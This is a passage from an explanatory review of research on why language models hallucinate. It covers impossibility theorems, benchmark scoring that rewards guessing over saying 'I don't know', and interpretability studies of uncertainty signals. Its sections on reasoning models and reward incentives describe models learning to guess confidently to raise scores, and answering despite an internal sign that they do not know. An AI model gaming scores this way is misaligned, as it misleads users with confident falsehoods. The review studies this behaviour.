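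Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) make a related objection in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They compare the task to predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s when either digit can come next. No learner can do that reliably, so the impossibility is easy to prove.

However, there are real questions that no program can always answer correctly. One is whether a given statement follows from others in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. A program that always answers "yes" or "no" to this question must sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues also list tasks that take too long for models with limited computing time, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is more than a million when n is 20. Both kinds of problem are better examples than the diagonal function, but they have little to do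 with why a model invents a birthday, since giving the right one takes no difficult computation.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on only the first 20 questions is wrong on infinitely many, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

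Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this into a theorem. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

where S is a randomly chosen question and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it. They prove that, with enough training data, a suitable method can make this probability as small as one likes, whatever the truth is. The training answers must all be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same source as the users' questions. Diagonalisation still applies, so the model may still be wrong on infinitely many questions.

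The proof uses rote memorisation. The program returns the stored answer to any question it has seen and an empty string for any other. Very long questions are rare, so it can ignore them. There are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough examples it will have seen nearly all that users are likely to ask.

By Suzuki and colleagues' formula, this requires more than 10⁵⁸ examples for an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 40 characters. They also show that no other method could do much better without assumptions about the truth, because one answer might reveal nothing about the next. So the theorem doesn't show that developers can eliminate hallucinations by collecting more text, although it does show that diagonalisation can't explain the errors users see. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the data or the training method is responsible for those errors.

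Under the theorem, the memoriser's empty string is a hallucination unless an empty answer is acceptable, but in ordinary terms the program has abstained. If its training answers are true, it never outputs a falsehood.

### Learning to produce valid sentences

In the second family of theorems, the learner has the more modest task of producing new valid sentences rather than answering particular questions. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets this up as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which could represent all grammatical sentences or all true ones. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, from a list of candidates known to the learner, and reveals its strings one at a time so that each eventually appears. After each example, the learner has to produce a string from K that the adversary hasn't shown, and it gets no feedback. The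 learner wins if it makes no errors after some point.

In the 1960s and 1970s, most results about such games were discouraging. Mark Gold and later Dana Angluin studied learners that have to work out which language K is, and for most interesting lists of candidates, identifying K is impossible. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that producing valid strings is always possible if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable collection).

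Their simplest example uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. If the adversary shows 5 and 11, the learner can safely produce 17, 23 and 29, because K contains all three whether its spacing is 6, 3, 2 or 1.

Other collections offer no such safe choice. An obvious strategy is to use the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far. But that candidate might contain all of K and some invalid strings as well, and valid examples would never expose the mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method is more cautious:

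1. After t examples, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Of the rest, keep only those that lie entirely inside every earlier surviving candidate. This leaves a chain of languages, each contained in the one before.
3. Produce a new string from the last language in the chain.

The examples eventually eliminate every earlier candidate that lacks part of K. From then on, K stays in the chain and every later candidate in the chain is contained in K, so the learner's strings are valid.

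Hallucination is therefore avoidable in this game, even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. But the learner can't detect when it has made its last error, and the theorem doesn't limit how many errors it makes before then. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when the examples are random, the chance that the learner can still produce an invalid string falls exponentially with the number of examples.

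### The cost in breadth

The cautious method may draw on smaller and smaller parts of K. As an extreme case, Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model that never hallucinates but is useless, because it only ever outputs "I am a language model".

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows with a simple collection that some loss of breadth can be unavoidable. One candidate in the collection contains all the integers. Each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upwards, such as "0 and up" or "−1 and up".

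Suppose the examples so far are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A cautious learner continues with 4, 5 and 6, which are valid under every remaining candidate, but if K is all the integers, the learner leaves out the negative ones. A bolder learner also produces −1, −2 and −3. If K contains only the integers from 0 up, these are all errors, and the learner cannot discover this from valid examples, however many it sees.

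Waiting for more examples doesn't solve the problem. Charikar and Pabbaraju ask what the learner would go on to produce if the examples stopped. From some point on, this planned output should contain only finitely many errors and, together with everything already shown or produced, cover all of K. The adversary can prevent this:

1. It lists 0, 1, 2 and so on. K might be "0 and up", so the learner must eventually adopt a plan with only finitely many negative numbers.
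2. The adversary then shows −1 and resumes counting upwards. K might now be "−1 and up", so the learner must eventually adopt a plan with only finitely many numbers below −1.
3. The adversary shows −2, and continues in the same way forever.

Every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers. But the learner keeps returning to plans that omit infinitely many negative numbers, so it never settles on a plan that covers K.

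Kalavasis and colleagues prove a more general version. It applies to any collection in which a learner can't identify K, and to any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do. If such a generator eventually produced all the unseen strings of K and nothing else, a program could use it to identify K, which Gold and Angluin had shown is impossible.

The conflict disappears if the learner also sees labelled examples of invalid strings. In the number game, learning that −1 is invalid rules out "all the whole numbers". Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The support is limited because in their proof every string eventually gets a label, while real feedback covers only a tiny share of what a model could write.

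Breadth is also a very strict requirement. A chatbot fails it if there are true sentences it could never write, even if no user would miss them.

### Trading errors for coverage

Later work measures how much of K the learner must leave out. Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a method that eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of any language in a countable collection, counting all its output over the whole game. No method can guarantee more, because strings the adversary has already shown don't count as the learner's, and these may make up the other half.

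*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows the learner to keep making errors as long as they become increasingly rare. For example, a learner that errs only on turns 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but makes only about 20 in its first million turns.

This helps most when the adversary permanently withholds much of K. If the examples cover only 1% of the language, the best earlier method guarantees that a learner that eventually stops making errors will produce at least 0.5% of it. If the learner may keep making errors at a vanishing rate, the guarantee rises to 99%. Strauss and colleagues also show that if the learner may use any fixed share of its turns for repetition, however small, it can cover all of K with a vanishing error rate. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the need to say something new, as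 it does in Das and Srivastava's work on innovation.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to proving that a certain rate of error is unavoidable. For any rate above zero, say 30%, they construct a collection of languages on which some learner can limit its errors to 30% of turns in the long run, but none can do better. For another collection, the adversary can stop any given learner from ever producing a valid string. However, these collections are uncountable, so no numbered list could include all their languages. Grammars and computer programs can be listed, so each of these collections must contain languages that no program could define.

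Allowing errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which a learner can eventually avoid all errors, but no learner can guarantee covering more than a vanishing fraction of the language, however often it is allowed to be wrong.

### Abstaining

In its web article, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Xu and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers a question outside its training data, there is some possible truth under which its answer is wrong. This is correct but does little to weaken OpenAI's argument, since the same is true of a calculator. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that can consult a database or another outside source of information about the truth.

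Other papers count abstention as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. Any sentence the model produces is wrong, and the paper treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* similarly says that refusal reveals incompleteness. A refusal does leave the user without an answer, but if hallucination means stating something false or unsupported, a model can avoid it here by saying that it can't meet the request.

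The table sets out what each result makes unavoidable, and what changes if the model may stay silent.

| Result | What is unavoidable | If the model may abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | For any model, at least one error under some possible truth | A model that never answers makes no errors |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Nothing in the long run, though errors may come first | Even the early errors are avoidable |
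| Charikar and Pabbaraju; Kalavasis and colleagues | For some collections, either continuing errors or incomplete coverage | Errors are avoidable, but coverage suffers |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | For some uncountable collections, errors on a fixed share of turns | The theorem doesn't apply, because the game requires a string every turn |

None of these theorems predicts how often a real model will hallucinate or what it will invent. Even the 30% in the last result describes a specially constructed collection, not a body of human knowledge. The theorems apply equally to o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, whose error rates on SimpleQA are very different.

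According to OpenAI, GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, but GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower.

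## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although o4-mini makes nearly three times as many errors (75% versus 26%).

According to the incentive account, assistants still hallucinate after post-training because most tests give no credit for saying "I don't know." Developers want good scores, and guessing raises them. OpenAI compares the model to a student facing a multiple-choice question, who will earn nothing by leaving it blank but might get it right by guessing.

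### When a guess pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

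OpenAI's preprint proves this for whatever a test-taker believes about which answers the marker will accept. The result also covers models that can search the web, because a model whose search fails must still choose between guessing and saying it does not know.

To make abstaining worthwhile, a test has to take points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

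p − L(1 − p)

This is greater than zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the correctness threshold, above which answering beats abstaining, is

t = L/(1 + L)

For example, a model that is 60% sure of its answer should give it under the first two penalties below but not under the others.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
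| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A test designer who wants a particular threshold can work backwards with L = t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. The SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so guessing raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%. A blind guess had a 20% chance of being right, so it gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option still did better by guessing.

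The preprint proposes that test designers write the threshold and the penalty into each question. If the penalty is hidden, no model can be best in general unless it is always right, because a model cautious enough for strict tests will score lower than a bolder one on lenient tests. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration. The model only has to sort its answers into those above the threshold and those below, without putting a number on its confidence. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions with different thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, for instance, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be right.

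### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues support the argument with a survey of popular benchmarks. In the preprint version, nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which a model's software fix must pass a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

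Some of these benchmarks are more relevant to invented facts than others. Someone who asks for a software repair can run the tests and discard a repair that fails, so it is reasonable to count only successes, but a user who asks for a stranger's birthday has no similar way to check the answer. Most of the survey is relevant to invented facts only if a habit of guessing carries over from mathematics and programming to questions of fact, and counting benchmarks can't show that it does.

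Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini gets 2 more right than GPT-5-mini and 49 more wrong. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks higher if the scoring deducts more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, for each wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a consistency check on the SimpleQA questions in their experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Such checks compare a model's answers over several attempts and withhold an answer if those answers differ. The check reduced errors but also accuracy, as one would expect if models sometimes give the right answer on one attempt and not on another. Adding it would therefore lower a model's place in a ranking by accuracy. When the question stated a scoring rule that penalized errors, a different system scored highest.

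The check raises the score if L times the number of errors it removes is greater than the number of right answers it removes. If it removes 10 errors and 4 right answers from every 100 questions, it lowers the score by 4 points when L is 0 and raises it by 26 when L is 3.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which system looks best, but weaker evidence that the check picks out the answers that should be withheld, because a model can raise a negative score by abstaining on questions chosen at random. The four models' negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

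### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false.

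In the fall of 2026, the rates of leading models differed enormously. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. (The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at their maximum setting.)

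GPT-6.2 Astra was also the second most accurate model on the test, after Claude Fable 5.2, so most of its answers were not false. The difference is clearer for models with more published figures. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% of the questions right, so its 11% is a share of the remaining 42%, or about 5 errors per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 65 right answers and 17 errors per 100 questions.

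A high hallucination rate doesn't always indicate bad judgement. For example, a model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time has a hallucination rate of 100% if it never abstains, even though answering is the better choice for any error penalty below 9. The rate also counts errors that the model had no reason to doubt, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and Argon got 50% right with a rate of 15%. That implies about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions for Astra and 7 or 8 for Argon. The next table uses these figures to estimate both models' scores under other penalties,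 assuming their answers stay the same.

| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 (published net scores) | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | About 28 | About 6 |
| 9 | About −18 | About −107 |

Astra scores clearly higher than Argon when errors carry no penalty, the two are almost level at a penalty of 1, and Argon scores clearly higher at a penalty of 3. Nobody told the models about the higher penalties, so the table doesn't show how well they could have adapted to them.

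Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis revised the questions. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's rate differently, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that early versions of the launch announcement gave it as 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later.

Some leaderboards no longer reward guessing on questions of fact. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on a benchmark of factual questions counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination on it counts for 5%. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, replacing one abstention with a right answer adds about 0.05 points to the index, and replacing it with a wrong answer subtracts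 0.1. The model should then guess only if it is at least two-thirds sure. But this benchmark is a small part of the index, and half of the total comes from coding and scientific tasks.

### Reasoning models

In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, developers can score answers as simply right or wrong, as benchmarks do. A model then gets no reward for abstaining, while a lucky guess reinforces the behavior that produced it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their ability from this kind of training, so the incentive account predicts that they will guess more unless the reward also discourages errors.

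Some results from 2025 fit this prediction. In its April documentation for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The earlier reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 16% of them, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. Yet o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right and wrong ones, but said that it needed more research to find the cause. The models differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

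But reasoning models don't have to guess. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it often abstains. Later models have not improved steadily. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had a rate of 64%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the revised test, the later GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra, at 59% against 50%.

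A 41-point fall with little change in accuracy is hard to explain by better knowledge alone. Something in the training presumably made the model more likely to abstain, but the published results don't identify it.

Knowing more and guessing less are separate abilities. Jackson and colleagues classify Claude 4.5 Haiku as a model with relatively low accuracy but a low hallucination rate. According to OpenAI, not guessing may even be easier for a small model, because one that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

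### Paying a model to abstain

A user can describe the rewards in the prompt instead of changing the training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 point, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. The models received no actual reward. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

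Rewarding abstention raises the probability of being correct, p, above which answering gives the higher expected score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4, then answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

The researchers used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. When a model abstained, they made it give its best guess to see whether it had held back mostly wrong answers or had just become less willing to answer.

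| Model | Answered, plain question | Wrong among those | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Nearly 100% | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% |

With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained selectively, withholding 64% of the answers that would have been wrong but also 19% of those that would have been right.

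All three parts of the prompt contributed. Without the stated rewards, GPT-5-mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%. The principles mattered most for Gemini and Llama, which responded only weakly to the rewards. For GPT-5-mini, a simpler method did slightly better than the full prompt. Zong and colleagues ranked its answers by stated confidence and dropped the least confident until the same number remained. Of the remaining answers, 32% were wrong.

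The models still answered too often under the scoring rules in the prompt. The published figures imply that GPT-5-mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21. Any of them could have earned 0.40 by abstaining every time. This matches what Kalai and colleagues found with larger models and a penalty for errors.

Models also don't seem to respond to stated rewards by calculating expected points. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed (from 41.8% to 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. Abstaining then earned more points than even a correct answer, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it was able to produce.

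### Do test scores cause the guessing?

Most benchmarks are meant for use after training, and their scores are not training rewards. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They could do so indirectly, because developers may keep the training methods that raise scores and drop the others, or may use the same kind of marking as the reward in training. Vempala, a co-author of the preprint, gives the second explanation in a talk about it and argues that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error and so destroys calibration.

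The second route makes the theory much stronger, because the calculation about guessing then applies directly to what the model learns. But companies seldom publish their rewards in detail, so outsiders can't tell how common this route is. The first route leaves developers with a choice, and they choose differently. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but their hallucination rates were 15% and 51%. Leaderboard pressure evidently doesn't force developers to build models that guess.

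Human raters could also push models to sound certain. In post-training, a rater who can't check a date may prefer a specific one to an admission of ignorance. Zong and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences made models' language more overconfident. But the preprint cites evidence that such training reduces hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Both can be true, since raters can recognise a popular myth more easily than a wrong birthday. If raters are the main cause, new scoring rules for benchmarks will help little, and developers will need to help raters check answers or instruct them to prefer an honest "I don't know".

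Users sometimes want a guess. Zong and colleagues describe someone who has been injured and asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say they don't know, but one who recently filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close. The right threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer or no answer would do, and the preprint acknowledges that no benchmark can set it for every use. This is more an objection to a universal penalty than to the incentive account. How a model presents its guess also matters. "Probably in the autumn" gives the user a useful estimate and makes the doubt clear, but a grading scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" may give it no credit.

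The incentive account also doesn't cover base models, whose errors the Is-It-Valid theorem explains without any reward for guessing. It doesn't specify what happens inside the model either. It requires only that training strengthens guessing, not that the model knows it is taking a test or wants a high score. The same reward could produce a model that has a usable signal of its own ignorance and answers anyway, or one that never learned to tell a known birthday from an invented one. Developers could teach the first model to act on its signal. They would have to create a signal in the second, and penalising errors before then might only make it abstain on easy questions as often as on hard ones.

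## Does a model register that it does not know?

According to the control-failure theory, a model has an internal signal that it lacks the answer but answers anyway, much as some confabulating patients can check their memories but don't. Training that rewards guessing would help explain this, because it never strengthens the link between the signal and declining to answer.

The theory depends on models having a signal for when they don't know an answer. Researchers have looked for this signal in how much a model's answers vary and in the numbers the model computes before it starts to answer.

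### Ten answers to the same question

A model that invents a birthday will often give a different date each time, so variation between answers can reveal guessing. The difficulty is that correct answers vary too, in their wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of words but the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure semantic entropy, which counts only differences in meaning:

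1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model can make this judgement.
3. Find the probability of each group, either from the probabilities the model gave to its answers or from the share of the ten answers in the group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. The table works this out for some invented sets of answers, using shares.

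| Ten answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France: Paris, in ten different wordings | 10 | 0 |
| The target of sotorasib: KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| An unknown birthday: four different dates | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| A misconception from the training data | 10 | 0 |

If each wording counted separately, the ten versions of "Paris" would have an entropy of 2.30, and the correct answer would look more doubtful than the invented birthdays.

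Farquhar and colleagues tested the method using a score called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity each averaged 0.69. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different launch dates for a television service, which raised the entropy of a correct answer.

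A method that can detect only arbitrary errors outperformed a classifier that could also have learned to detect consistent ones, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors are a principal kind. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have been weak.

High semantic entropy also doesn't show that a model registers its own ignorance. An observer calculates it from ten runs, and in any one run the model has no access to the other nine answers. But The Decoder, a technology news site, describes later work in which simple classifiers predicted semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer, so that activity contains some information about how much the answers would vary.

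### Errors that don't vary

The misconception in the table scores 0, just like the correct answer. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

A model can be confident of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put extra text before each question. In one version, the text was a child's request for help with a school project. In another, it described two students taking a hard test and included a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

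Simhi and colleagues measured the models' certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off. Post-training seemed to make this worse. In the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about 20% of errors began with a word the model had given a probability of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about 20% began with a word given a probability of at least 0.9.

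The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the Mistral assistant on one question set, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error with either introduction did so with both, compared with 8% for random samples of its errors. However, in the story about Alice and Bob, Alice is the smarter of the two, Bob only has to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a wrong answer from Bob may be a sensible continuation. The child's request doesn't have this problem, so it provides better evidence that models make confident errors despite having the knowledge.

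Kim and colleagues measured how often errors persist. They gave trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then reworded each question and varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. The table shows the results with ten rewordings for the questions the models got wrong at first.

| Outcome across all versions of the question | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also invites "I don't know" |
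| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Confidently wrong every time | 36% | 4% |

So the models admitted uncertainty on most of the questions they had got wrong in every rewording once the instructions invited them to, as the control-failure theory predicts. But a single admission was enough to move a question out of the bottom row, and the experiment doesn't show how often the same invitation would make the models decline questions they can answer. The top row has a similar weakness, because one right answer counted as evidence of knowledge. Gemma answered the typical question in that row correctly in only 17% of rewordings and Llama in 13%, and some of those right answers may have been lucky.

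Kim and colleagues also tested seven existing detectors that use some measure of uncertainty. On average, the detectors missed half of the confident errors that remained after the invitation, but their miss rates varied widely. Detectors that used a model's internal activity did best on persistent errors, and those that relied on expressions of doubt in the answer did worst.

### Familiar names

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to break a hidden state down into a small number of "features", some of which correspond to things a person would recognise.

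In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in language models that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*.

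Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features in the assistant version of the model. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show what the features can do rather than what they normally do. Removing the "unknown" feature altogether was a better test, and it made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

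The features came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the assistant. Pretraining had apparently already taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to abstention. If this is common, developers may be able to make models abstain more accurately by building on a distinction the models already make.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the features for known names during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

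The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

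The signal in the Karpathy example was wrong because it reflected how familiar the name was, not whether the model could recall a paper he wrote. This is not quite a control failure, since the model didn't override a correct signal. The same mistake might help explain why false references are so common even though the same papers appear in many places. A question about a well-known author would switch off the default refusal whether or not the model could produce a real title. But this is one example in one model, and the mechanism is only part of the explanation even in that model. Strengthening the "unknown name" features, for instance, wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

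Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature closer to what the control-failure theory requires. In an assistant version of an older Gemma model, the feature was active just before the answer, and in ordinary text it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Among questions the model answered, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So the model sometimes had an internal sign of uncertainty and answered anyway, although the sign was far from reliable.

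### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on three benchmarks. One has questions with no definite answer, another has questions about a passage that may not include the answer, and the third has multi-step questions, some with a necessary document removed.

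Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues collected the words that typically begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Unsure", and treated all others as beginning an answer. They then defined a margin for each prompt x:

Δ(x) = (highest logit among words that begin an answer) − (highest logit among words that begin an abstention)

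If the margin is positive, the model is more likely to answer than to abstain. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the most likely answering word was about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstaining word. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

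Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about whether a question is answerable. That is true but doesn't prove much, because the prompt contains this information too. Anyone can read the passage and see that the answer is missing, and a classifier trained on hidden states might work it out the same way. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

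This is possible because the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, each of which raises or lowers it. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every component and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them. A component counted as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They call these two groups of components, which together made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components, the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

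Components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering grew over the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. In cases where the model abstained, the push then fell sharply in the remaining layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because this later correction is often too weak to reverse the earlier build-up.

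Removing the components gave a more complicated picture:

| Components removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Average change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

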